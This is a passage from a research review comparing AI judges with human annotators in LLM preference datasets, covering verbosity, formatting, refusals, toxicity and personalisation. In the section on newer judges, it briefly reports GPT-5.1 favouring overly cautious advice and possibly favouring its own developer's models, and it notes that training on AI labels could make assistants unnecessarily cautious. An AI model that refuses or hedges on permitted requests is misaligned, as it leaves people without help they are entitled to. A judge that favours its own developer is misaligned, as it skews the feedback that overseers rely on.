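Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labelled each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs, so we can compare groups of people with each other and with a model. Findeis and colleagues split the human labels into two expert sets and two non-expert sets, each covering every pair, and calculated the strength of 40 traits in each set. The table shows the five traits on which the judges differed most.

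| Trait | Experts (two sets) | Non-experts (two sets) | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

All the judges favoured and disfavoured the same traits here, but experts generally had the weakest preferences and GPT-4-Turbo the strongest. The differences are small. One response was more verbose in 96% of pairs, so these strengths imply that the more verbose response won about 66% of the time with experts, 69% with non-experts and 70% with GPT-4-Turbo. The gap between non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo is within the margin of error for verbosity, but not for formal language.

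On the other 35 traits, the judges' strengths differed by no more than 0.06. For common traits this is good evidence of agreement, but rare traits always have low strengths. Humour separated only 2% of the pairs, so even completely opposite preferences would have produced a difference of only 0.04.

### Do models follow simpler rules?

Findeis and colleagues suggest that the stronger preferences may arise because AI judges follow simpler rules than humans, and non-experts follow simpler rules than experts. If a judge mostly picks the longer and better formatted response, those traits will predict its choices well. They will predict less well for a judge who also considers whether an argument is sound, because that judge will sometimes choose the shorter response.

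The MultiPref figures fit this explanation and others. Across the five traits, the experts' strengths are between 84% and 94% of the non-experts'. We would see roughly this pattern if experts followed the same preferences as non-experts in six pairs out of seven and chose for unrelated reasons in the seventh. Those reasons could include specialist knowledge, carelessness or personal taste, and we can't tell which from the strengths alone. Each human set also pools several annotators, whose different tastes partly cancel out, while GPT-4-Turbo is one judge.

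Another test of the idea is how well attributes predict each judge's choices. The attribute weights that Li and colleagues fitted predicted GPT-4-Turbo's choices better than human choices (86.8% against 78.1%). GPT-4-Turbo's role as scorer can't fully explain this, because the figures were also above 84% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen-72B-Chat, which had no part in the scoring.

The small models are a problem for the explanation that simple rules make models predictable. The weights predicted only 73.8% of Qwen-7B-Chat's choices and 75.5% of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's, both lower than for humans. If the explanation were right, we would expect the least capable models to be at least as predictable as the larger ones. Predictability seems to depend heavily on how consistently a judge applies its preferences, whether its rules are simple or complicated.

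A more recent study of fiction shows why the two are easy to confuse. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares an AI judge with human readers on pairs of stories. One story in each pair comes from a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The AI judge agreed with the humans on 64.9% of choices, but it favoured the reasoning models almost every time, while the readers' preferences varied from person to person and across model families.

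The judge's scores were also related to more surface features than the human preferences were. Stories with shorter sentences scored higher for engagement, with a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and score. This could explain why the judge preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o, since GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter. But sentence length doesn't account for all of the judge's choices. It chose the reasoning model, R1, in 19 out of 20 DeepSeek pairs, even though the stories in those pairs hardly differed in sentence length.

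There is therefore good evidence that capable AI judges apply their preferences more consistently than a pooled group of people, but much weaker evidence on whether those preferences are simpler. To test that, researchers would need to fit weights to each person's choices separately and compare them with the weights for a single model.

### Judging compared with writing

The qualities a judge favors may also differ from those of its own writing. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* introduces PROFILE, a method for comparing the two. The researchers scored responses on factors including length, invented facts and how well a response matched the purpose of the source text. The responses were summaries of Reddit posts, answers to academic questions on Reddit, and answers based on documents.

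For judging, eight models chose between existing responses. For writing, each model produced five responses to the same prompt, one intended to earn each score from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the response with the higher intended score as the one it preferred. In both cases they calculated a score for each factor:

$$\tau_{14} = \frac{C-D}{C+D+T}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in which the preferred response shows more of the factor, $D$ is the number in which it shows less, and $T$ is the number of ties. They then ranked the factors and used Kendall's tau to compare each model's ranking with the human one. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

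On summaries, GPT-4o's tau was 0.822 when judging and 0.156 when writing. This means it put about 91% of pairs of factors in the same order as humans when judging, but only about 58% when writing. Gemini 1.5 had the highest tau for writing, at 0.289.

Length was the main reason for the difference. GPT-4o wrote longer summaries when aiming for a higher score (length had a factor score of 0.978), while humans cared most about whether a summary matched the purpose and formality of the original post. Humans also disliked summaries with many words that weren't in the post (−0.167), but GPT-4o used more of these words when aiming for a higher score (0.472).

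The writing test is somewhat artificial. A model asked for a summary worth 1 out of 5 may produce a very short one because that is an easy way to write badly. The researchers found that responses intended to score 5 were the most similar to the models' normal output. This supports using them as examples of what the models usually write, but it doesn't show that the difference between a 1 and a 5 reflects a preference that influences normal writing. The calculation treats ties differently in the two settings, so the ranks are easier to compare than the scores.

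A model can rank factors similarly to humans without making similar choices, and vice versa. Mixtral and a version of Tulu 2.5 both agreed with humans on only about 52% of summaries, but when judging, the rank correlation (tau) between their factors and humans' was 0.244 for Mixtral and 0.511 for Tulu.

### What newer judges change

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 recent AI judges on 50,013 response pairs from 17 datasets. Unlike in the earlier study, each judge scored the attributes itself. It chose an overall winner and, in separate questions, said which response showed more of each of 87 attributes, with the responses shown in both orders. This made it possible to tell whether judges disagreed because they saw different qualities in the responses or because they weighted those qualities differently.

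Differences in how judges weighted the attributes were important. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons on average. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all 19 found plan B more specific and all 18 with a consistent view found plan A more insightful. The 85.9% average excludes two judges that were strongly biased by the order of the responses. It also includes an attribute only when each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which removes many of the hardest comparisons.

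A small human study also found more agreement on individual attributes than on overall choices. In 21 cases, seven people agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons and 57.6% of overall choices, but the researchers had picked the cases by hand and tested only two or three attributes in each.

When judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time. So even among recent models, the choice of scorer could strongly affect a weight for correctness. GPT-4-Turbo's 76.19% for avoiding severe errors is harder to trust as a result, because another scorer might have marked different errors.

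The problem may not extend to attributes in general. Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's choices first to its own attribute comparisons and then to a set shared by all the judges. The fitted weights predicted about 82% of choices either way, so using a judge's own comparisons doesn't seem to make its choices much more predictable on average.

The newer judges also suggest that advanced models don't always put correctness first. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy. The average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.609, or 0.575 with shared attribute scores. This is lower than the similarities of 0.74 to 0.88 among models from 2023, though the attributes and fitting methods were different. Noise alone doesn't explain the low correlation, because weights fitted to separate halves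 of a judge's choices agreed closely, with a reliability of at least 0.911.

AI judges' preference for long, formal responses has been more persistent. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), human judges tended to prefer concise, informal comments on questions about academic life, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal ones. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers to research questions in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), but Skywork, a trained reward model, had almost no preference for length.

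The AI judges in the citation study also shared the human preference for answers with more diverse citations, but more strongly. All four favoured such answers, by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points. They could not look up the cited papers, so they were rewarding the appearance of good sourcing.

GPT-5.1 was also more cautious than people. One feature described advice that went into detail beyond telling someone to call the police, and another described advice that focused on facts and formal legal or medical processes instead of self-help such as surveillance or lawsuits. The win-rate change for each feature was about 16 points higher for GPT-5.1 than for Reddit users. This is consistent with GPT-4-Turbo's milder treatment of harmless responses to unsafe queries. GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than humans did. It might recognise and favour its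 developer's models, or it might favour a style they share.

### Consequences for AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, these differences affect what the reward model learns. From the MultiPref strengths, we estimate that a reward model with verbosity as its only input would learn a weight of about 0.67 from the experts' labels and 0.84 from GPT-4-Turbo's labels on the same responses. The model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels would therefore reward extra length about 25% more, even though both the experts and GPT-4-Turbo usually prefer longer responses.

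An AI judge that reliably penalises severe errors gives the reward model a clearer signal than human voters who often miss them. But it can only penalise errors it recognises, and the disagreements over factual accuracy suggest that developers should check its factual judgements against verified answers. On questions of taste, a single consistent judge also hides disagreement between people, as it did with the stories.

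Training on AI labels might produce assistants that admit their limits more readily, because GPT-4-Turbo penalized such admissions less than Arena voters did. It could also make assistants unnecessarily cautious. GPT-5.1, for example, favored formal processes, which is helpful to someone in danger but frustrating if they have already tried them.

The feedback a developer gets depends on both the judge and the form of the labels. A base model and its fine-tuned version may provide similar feedback if the developer trains only on which response the judge prefers, but the fine-tuned version's feedback will be much more extreme if the developer uses the judge's probabilities.

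PROFILE's results suggest that a model can be a useful judge even if its own writing doesn't match human preferences. In a test on 100 Reddit posts, GPT-4o chose between two summaries and explained its choice, and the model that had written them used this feedback to write a better one. When GPT-4o was also the writer, its changes correlated with human priorities at a tau of 0.45. Without feedback, tau was −0.07 and −0.29 for two ways of revising the summaries. The test was small and used written feedback, not reinforcement learning.

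Developers can also change a judge's priorities directly. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to labels from the target dataset. Agreement with those labels on held-out pairs rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.48% to 71.97%. Without one benchmark that had unusually clear differences in style, the average gain was 4 points. Some of the target labels came from models or benchmarks, so the figures don't measure agreement with people alone.

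With 256 labels per dataset, this method worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested. With all the available labels, fine-tuning was better for three of the four. The full method requires 174 questions per pair, because it asks about 87 attributes in two orders. Using only the six most important attributes reduced this to 12 questions and kept most of the improvement for all four judges. But fitting the weights to Arena votes would teach the judge those voters' dislike of responses that admit limits, so developers still have to decide whose preferences to copy.

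## How one attribute is rewarded in one dataset and penalised in another

Weights fitted to Arena votes describe Arena voters, and the same attribute can have a weight of the opposite sign when fitted to labels from another dataset. The two groups of judges may have different tastes. The sign may also differ because the datasets contain different prompts and responses, or because the judges had different instructions.

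### What the responses make it possible to measure

Judges can only express a preference on an attribute that differs between the two responses. Movva and colleagues show that these differences depend heavily on how a dataset's creators generate the responses. PRISM's creators used 21 models at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. When a user asks about abortion, one of these models may answer in detail while another declines to discuss it. In Community Alignment, all four responses to a prompt come from one model told to vary the values they express.

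PRISM's responses vary mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Three of the 23 features that Movva and colleagues could name in PRISM concern whether a response mentions being an AI or an assistant. The 31 named features in Community Alignment are mostly about content, such as eco-friendly options, luxury, time management and food, and none describes a refusal. Community Alignment's labels can therefore show whether annotators like luxury recommendations, but they contain almost no evidence of how those annotators feel about refusals.

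Movva and colleagues attribute this contrast to how responses were sampled, since participants in both datasets were asked to start conversations guided by their values. But PRISM participants chose to make only 2,440 of 7,960 English conversations about their values, according to *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025). They made another 2,427 about a controversial topic and 3,093 about anything they liked. The prompts in the two datasets therefore probably differed too.

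The choice of pairs also affects the size of the measured effects. From each PRISM turn, Movva and colleagues compared only the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one. On Reddit, they kept a pair only if the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the losing comment. Leaving out pairs with similar scores tends to make effects look larger, so comparing the direction of an effect across datasets is safer than comparing its size.

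### Harmlessness

The datasets conflict most clearly over refusals. The table shows the win-rate change for several features with length held constant, and the share of pairs in which each feature was active. PKU-SafeRLHF was made for safety training.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Win-rate change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
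| Chatbot Arena | contains no sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | gives no actionable harmful or unethical advice | +14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |

Arena voters penalised refusals, while the labels in the other two datasets favoured them. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. One response usually refused a toxic request correctly, the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Voters also disliked responses without sexual content, even in pairs with no explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain this preference.

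Findeis and colleagues found a similar pattern in Arena data. One response was more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 comparisons, but in those 70, agreement between offensiveness and the vote had a kappa of 0.74, which means the more offensive response won about 87% of the time. The trait's strength is only 0.005 because it is so rare. Many of the losing responses may have been refusals, in which case voters may have chosen the more offensive response because it answered the prompt.

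The datasets also contain different kinds of harm. The four Arena examples that Movva and colleagues publish are all requests for fiction with sexual, degrading or violent content. The HH-RLHF features are about advice on violent or illegal acts. Someone could consistently want a model to write a lurid story and refuse to help with a burglary, and their labels would fit both datasets.

The refusal feature also covers more than refusals. A model that searched the Arena data for explicit refusals found them in 8.8% of pairs, but the feature was active in 16%. Nearly half of the pairs behind the 31-point penalty, or more, may therefore contain no outright refusal. Some probably contain partial answers or warnings, which Arena voters also disliked. Cautious, noncommittal framing was associated with a 21-point drop in win rate.

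### Humour and politeness

Movva and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised a response's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, a feature that includes jokes, exclamations and emojis. PRISM participants disliked it, and this was the largest effect in PRISM among the features compared.

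The evidence about humour itself is weaker than these contrasts suggest. Movva and colleagues scored a feature that describes flippant jokes given *instead of* substantive advice, so an annotator who rejects such a response may simply want the advice. None of these results shows how people judge a useful answer that is also funny. The PRISM result is even less specific, because a dislike of exclamations or emojis alone could produce it.

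Even on Reddit, joking seems to help only slightly. Witty jokes or one-liners had a win-rate change of +3 points, compared with +7 for informal language or slang. Curt, dismissive quips had a change of −3.

Politeness follows a similar pattern to informality. Findeis and colleagues report that PRISM resembles Arena in favouring verbose, confident and factually correct responses, but that its participants preferred more polite and less casual language. This comparison depends on scoring politeness, which is hard to do, and the two human scorers' agreement on when it applied was barely above chance.

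Small differences in wording can also matter. In PRISM, the feature "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" had a win-rate change of +5 points, while "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone" had a change of −8 points. The descriptions sound almost identical, so at least one must leave out something that affected the choices, unless the +5 is noise. The same caution applies when two features with similar names conflict across datasets.

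### Admitting uncertainty

For acknowledged limitations, the conflict mostly disappears. Annotators in several datasets disliked uncertainty when it took the place of an answer.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Win-rate change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points | 23% |
| PRISM | expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
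| PRISM | won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| Reddit | gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |

Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05 in Arena. Multiplying HH-RLHF's win-rate change by the share of pairs puts it on roughly the same scale and gives −0.14 × 0.23, or about −0.03. Both Arena voters and HH-RLHF annotators therefore penalised this attribute, although Arena voters also penalised refusals and HH-RLHF annotators rewarded them. HH-RLHF annotators seem to have distinguished between refusing to help with something harmful and being unable to answer an ordinary question.

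PRISM participants disliked responses that declined to take any position, but they also disliked firm opinions on disputed subjects. They preferred neutral discussions of religion (+9 points) and substantive answers about abortion (+11). Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted the model to engage with the topic in a balanced way. A single weight for "uncertainty" would combine their dislike of evasion with their preference for balance.

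Response B in the Hundred Years' War pair answers the main question correctly and admits ignorance only about the number of dead, so none of these features quite matches it. Movva and colleagues' results also leave out factual questions of this kind.

### Formatting

Some attributes, such as structured formatting, are rewarded across datasets. In Arena, using Markdown-style headings, lists and bold text was associated with a 19-point increase in win rate. In Community Alignment, using narrative prose instead of a list was associated with a 48-point decrease, the largest effect among that dataset's named features. Movva and colleagues found that only structured formatting and direct, on-topic answers consistently predicted choices across datasets.

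Findeis and colleagues' figures support the Arena result. More structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, and the responses differed on it in 7,082 of 10,000 pairs, so the more structured response won about 62% of those pairs, equivalent to a win-rate change of 24 points. Movva and colleagues' estimate may be lower because they hold length constant.

Some features complicate this agreement. Avoiding lists was associated with a 6-point increase in win rate in Arena, and giving a single high-level response without lists was associated with a 5-point increase in PRISM. People may like structure in general but find a list unnecessary when the question calls for one answer.

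### Toxic prompts and toxic responses in PRISM

Preferences can conflict within a dataset too. Kyrychenko and colleagues scored the opening prompts and responses in PRISM with Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, which estimates how likely a text is to have a given attribute. In Perspective, a toxic comment is one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Toxicity is different from harmful information, since instructions for making a weapon can be polite.

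PRISM participants rated each response on a 100-point slider, and the highest-rated model continued the conversation. Kyrychenko and colleagues could therefore study separately what predicts a response's rating and what predicts whether it gets the highest rating. They controlled for attributes such as reasoning and compassion, and allowed for differences between users, conversations and models.

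Toxicity had opposite effects on the two outcomes. A rise of 10 percentage points in the estimated probability of toxicity lowered a response's rating by about 6% but raised its odds of coming first by about 8%. (We recalculated both figures from the published coefficients. The paper gives 4.8% and 10.7%, but it takes a tenth of the effect of going from 0% to 100%, which is not the effect of a 10-point rise.)

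Both results can be true if users disagree strongly about toxic responses. Suppose each conversation has four responses, and three of them score 70. The toxic one scores 95 in three conversations out of ten and 10 in the rest. Its average is only 35.5, but it comes first 30% of the time, compared with about 23% for each of the others. A dataset that keeps only the winner would make toxicity seem preferred, even though most users rated the toxic response 10.

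Users who wrote more toxic prompts rated toxic responses higher. Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that a model personalised to such users could create a feedback loop of negative content. But this result doesn't show whether these users like toxicity in general. Someone who asks for an insulting poem should rate an insulting response highly, but might want a courteous answer to their next question.

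Toxic prompts also tended to receive responses that were more toxic and, surprisingly, more compassionate. Users who wrote these prompts were therefore choosing from different options from other users, so the prompts influenced what the labels could measure before anyone rated a response.

### The penalty on sustainability

Movva and colleagues doubt that the 34-point penalty on sustainability in Community Alignment means the annotators were hostile to environmentalism. They doubt it partly because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and partly because of what they found when they read the pairs.

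One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The annotator chose a response that recommended a classic black tuxedo over one that began by saying sustainability should come first and suggested renting or buying second-hand. Another user, a beginner, wanted to build a website. The chosen response started with the site's purpose and audience, while the rejected one opened with the environmental impact of websites and recommended a host that runs on renewable energy. In both cases, an annotator who cares deeply about the climate could find the rejected response unhelpful.

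The way the dataset was built makes this kind of irrelevance likely, because a model that has to write four responses with different values will sometimes force a value into a question that has little to do with it. If irrelevance explains the penalty, annotators should also have penalised other themes, whatever their politics, and they did penalise many of them. Responses lost about 20 points for emphasising community, 19 for technology, 14 for an economic framing and 10 for luxury. Hostility to environmentalism would not explain the penalties for luxury and technology.

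Irrelevance is probably the main explanation, but politics may also have contributed. The effect of sustainability varied significantly with annotators' political views and, less strongly, with their country. Annotators did not reject every theme, since they favoured traditional, cautious choices that respect authority, by 17 points.

One annotator chose a response that recommended a Barcelona restaurant making paella with organic, locally sourced ingredients, and gave the local and sustainable ingredients as a reason. Here sustainability added something useful to the answer. To test the irrelevance explanation, researchers could estimate the effect separately for prompts where the environment matters, such as a request for a low-emission commute. If the penalty disappeared there, it would reflect a preference for relevant answers.

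### Why the datasets conflict

The datasets differ in their judges, instructions, prompts and responses, so it is hard to attribute a conflict between them to any one of these factors. A few comparisons hold some of the factors fixed.

The type of judge seems to have a fairly small effect when the pairs stay the same. On MultiPref, the strength of a trait differed by at most 0.08 between experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo. Findeis and colleagues report a difference of at most 0.02 between two sets of labels from the same type of human annotator, so the type of judge does matter. But unlike Arena voters, MultiPref's annotators were not judging answers to their own prompts.

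Different labelling instructions probably explain much of the conflict over harmlessness. Workers on HH-RLHF's harmlessness task had to pick the more harmful response, so the reversed labels favour the safer one almost by definition, even if a worker liked the harmful one more. Arena voters had no such instruction and could choose the response they wanted. The two datasets might therefore differ on refusals even if the same people had labelled both.

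PRISM provides some evidence about the effect of prompts, because the participants, models and rating method were largely the same across its three kinds of conversation. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that well-reasoned, nuanced responses got higher ratings in all three. On our recalculation, a 10-point rise in the estimated probability of nuanced reasoning increased ratings by about 11% in open conversations and 17% in controversial ones. Toxicity clearly improved a response's odds of coming first only in controversial conversations. Participants chose their own topics, so these differences may partly reflect who chose to discuss controversies.

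The source of the responses can also change what an attribute means. Reddit voters favoured anecdotes and encouragement over concrete guidance by 10 points, while in PRISM, personal stories lowered a response's rating. People wrote the Reddit comments, so their stories could be true, but a language model that describes its own divorce has invented it, and a user has good reason to object. The PRISM evidence is mixed, however, because Movva and colleagues also found a 6-point penalty for impersonal advice without anecdotes or digressions.

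Movva and colleagues chose features for their cross-dataset comparison partly because they found them interesting, and a reversal is more interesting than agreement. Their comparison therefore shows that preferences can conflict between datasets, but not how often they do.

### What happens when developers mix datasets

Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one model. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways, because standard RLHF does not explicitly model disagreement.

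A simplified calculation shows how the proportions can decide the result. Suppose a reward model's only input is whether a response refuses. Ignoring length, a win-rate change of −31 points means that refusals win 34.5% of the relevant Arena pairs. A change of +14 means that they win 57% of the relevant HH-RLHF pairs. If Arena supplies a share $s$ of the relevant pairs in the mixture, refusals win

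$$0.345\,s + 0.57\,(1-s)$$

of them. This equals 50% when $s$ is about 0.31. With a larger share from Arena, the reward model learns to penalise refusals, and with a smaller share it learns to reward them. The sign of the weight then depends on how many pairs the developer took from each source, and neither group of annotators need hold the resulting preference.

Mixing equal numbers of pairs from the two datasets would not give them equal influence, because the refusal feature was active in 16% of Arena pairs, while the HH-RLHF feature was active in 9%. At those rates, the developer would need about four HH-RLHF pairs for every Arena pair to bring the weight to zero.

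Real reward models also take the prompt as input, so they don't have to average preferences across all prompts. If the Arena pairs concern lurid fiction and the HH-RLHF pairs concern violent crime, a model could learn to reward compliance for the first and refusal for the second. Opposing preferences are more likely to cancel out when similar prompts have opposite labels, or when the model can't detect the difference that mattered to the annotators. A model could also apply a preference too widely, for example by applying Community Alignment's penalty on sustainability to questions about reducing emissions.

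Combining datasets reinforces the preferences they share. If annotators in most sources favour headings and lists, adding more datasets strengthens that preference, while preferences about jokes or refusals may weaken or reverse. A mixture meant to represent a wider range of people could therefore produce a model that has firm preferences about formatting but only weak ones on the questions that divide those people.

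## Individual annotators, stated priorities and unstable judgements

A pooled attribute weight can hide differences between people, as the averages for Arena voters did. The strong preference for lists over narrative prose in Community Alignment could mean that nearly everyone prefers lists, or that a large majority outweighs a minority who prefer prose. In the second case, a reward model that doesn't take the user into account favors lists even for the people who prefer prose.

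### Estimating a weight for each annotator

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could separate these possibilities with a random-slope model. This is a logistic regression in which the weight, or slope, can differ between annotators:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a}\, z_j + \gamma\,\ell), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more response A shows feature $j$ than the other response does, in standard deviations, and $\ell$ is again the difference in length. Each annotator $a$ has a weight $\beta_{j,a}$, modelled as a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$. The larger $\tau_j$ is, the more annotators differ in the weight they give feature $j$. Movva and colleagues fitted a regression for each annotator and then combined the estimates, allowing for how imprecise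 each one was.

The last column of the table is our calculation from the published means and spreads.

| Feature of the response | Average weight | Spread between annotators | Share with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| narrative prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| drafts text in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
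| direct, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| doesn't discuss food | +0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Annotators differ more over prose versus lists than over any other feature. An annotator with the average weight of −0.37 strongly favours lists, one who is a standard deviation above the average is almost indifferent (0.05), and those with higher weights prefer prose. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation gives 19%, which matches apart from rounding. This suggests that the 18% comes from the fitted curve and is not a count of people. If the annotators form two distinct groups, a single bell curve will describe the minority badly.

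The last row shows why the share alone can mislead. Nearly two in five annotators lean the other way on food, but almost nobody has a strong view, so a pooled weight near zero describes most of them well. That weight would be much less informative if the spread were 0.42.

Movva and colleagues also tested whether weights differ between demographic groups. The preference for lists varied significantly with age, education and gender, but not with country or politics. The reaction to cultural or spiritual reflections varied most clearly with politics. These tests detect differences but don't measure their size. The published formulas have no term for individual annotators, so a few prolific annotators with unusual tastes could make their whole group look different.

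### Personalising only some attributes

A developer who knows which attributes divide people can adjust those for each person and leave the rest alone, which Movva and colleagues call selective personalisation. They fitted one set of weights to annotators with fewer than 100 labels. For each of the other annotators, they used between 1 and 16 conversations to estimate a personal correction to the weight for prose, starting from the assumption that the correction was probably small. The other weights stayed the same for everyone.

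With 16 conversations, this one correction raised AUC on the annotator's remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, picking those whose responses differed most in format worked better than picking at random.

The gain is modest, but unlike adapting the whole model to a user, this method lets a developer decide in advance which attributes the correction applies to. Giving someone paragraphs instead of bullet points carries little risk, but adapting to their politics could leave them with a model that only confirms their views.

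### Asking people what matters to them

It would be simpler to ask users what they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a working paper, tests how well this works with data from PRISM. Before PRISM's participants talked to any model, they rated in a survey, from 0 to 100, how important it was that a model be factual, safe, creative and so on. The paper compares these stated priorities with the ratings that 1,396 of the participants later gave to 29,347 responses.

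Each participant rated up to four responses to the same opening prompt. Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each response and estimated how much each feature added to the rating. They compared only responses within the same conversation and adjusted for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen. Seven of the features were proxies for attributes in the survey, and the other five, including length and formatting, were properties that were not in the survey.

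| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" language | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with preference, although participants had not been asked about it. PRISM instructed its models to stay under 50 words, so the result reflects a preference for longer answers among short ones and does not show that people want long answers. In later turns, where participants compared two responses from the same model, the figure for length fell to 1.84.

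To link the survey to the ratings, Chen and colleagues let each person's weight depend on their stated priority:

$$\text{weight of attribute } k \text{ for person } i = \beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

Many participants rated nearly everything as important, so $S_{ik}$ measures how far a person's rating of attribute $k$ is above or below their own average. It is 1 if the rating is one standard deviation above that average. If people reward what they say they value, $\gamma_k$ should be positive.

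The answer depended on how the researchers measured the attribute. They tried three ways:

- **Text proxies** are single features, such as the number of caution phrases for safety.
- **Composites** combine all twelve features, weighted by how well they predict what participants said they perceived in a response.
- **Perceived profiles** ignore the text and use other participants' average opinion of the model that wrote the response, for example how safe they found its answers.

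The table gives $\gamma_k$ for each, with all three in the same regression.

| Attribute | Text proxy | Composite | Perceived profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects my values | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Creative | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Well written | −0.20 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Factual | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Multiple viewpoints | −0.19 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Safe | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Helpful | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
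| **Average** | **0.00** | **0.33** | **0.85** |

Stated priorities had no average relationship with what people rewarded when the analysis used text proxies, but the relationship was clear when it used perceived profiles. People who emphasized safety more gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had found safe.

A perceived profile describes a model, so every answer from that model gets the same value. There were only 21 models, and the ones people found safe were usually also the ones they found helpful and factual, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the profiles measured anything beyond general quality. When they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average fell from 0.93 (with the profiles analysed separately) to −0.06. When they removed the quality that all seven profiles shared, 0.29 remained. Some of the link is therefore specific to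 the attribute, but much of the 0.85 seems to depend on general quality.

### "Safe" as a word and as a count of phrases

The participants gave safety an average importance of 80.5 out of 100, yet caution phrases, the proxy for safety, added almost nothing to their ratings. This gap may reflect how the proxy works rather than participants ignoring safety when rating.

The program counts expressions such as "consult a", "risk", "safely" and "it is important to note" as caution phrases. It therefore finds one in "Yes, you can safely mix those", even if the two chemicals produce a toxic gas, and none in "I cannot help with that", even when the reply is to someone who wants to poison a neighbour. This helps explain why the count predicts perceived safety so weakly (−0.01 on a standardised scale). None of the twelve features predicted perceived safety well, and the best, coherence, reached only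 0.04.

People in PRISM also had few chances to reward safety. They rated the responses they chose at 85.1 out of 100 for safety on average, higher than for any other attribute. If most of the alternatives were about as safe, a preference for safety would hardly show in their choices. The 0.05 is good evidence that people don't reward caution phrases as such, but we can't infer much from it about how much they value safety.

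With text proxies alone, Chen and colleagues would have found a gap between what participants said and what they did, and might have concluded that participants lacked self-knowledge. The perceived profiles show that at least part of the gap came from the measurement. They don't prove that people understand their own choices well, because an average over many raters is also less noisy than a count of phrases, and that alone could strengthen the relationship.

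Participants' requests for shorter or longer answers predicted their length weights, but their stated priorities relative to one another did not. Participants could write comments after each conversation, and a program searched these for such requests. In the fitted model, someone who had asked for shorter answers in half of their earlier conversations would have a length weight about 1.75 points lower, compared with an average of 5.56. The program found only about one in five requests, so better detection could change the size of the effect.

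Participants also rated their reasons for choosing a response, such as "I chose this response because it was helpful". These ratings closely matched how helpful they said the response was and had little relation to its measured features. Participants may have reported their reasons accurately, but they gave both ratings together after the conversation, so an overall impression may again have influenced both.

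Developers therefore learn little about what length or format users want by asking on a settings page whether they prefer "safe" or "factual" answers. They are more likely to find out by asking "do you want shorter answers?"

### Why personal data helps so little

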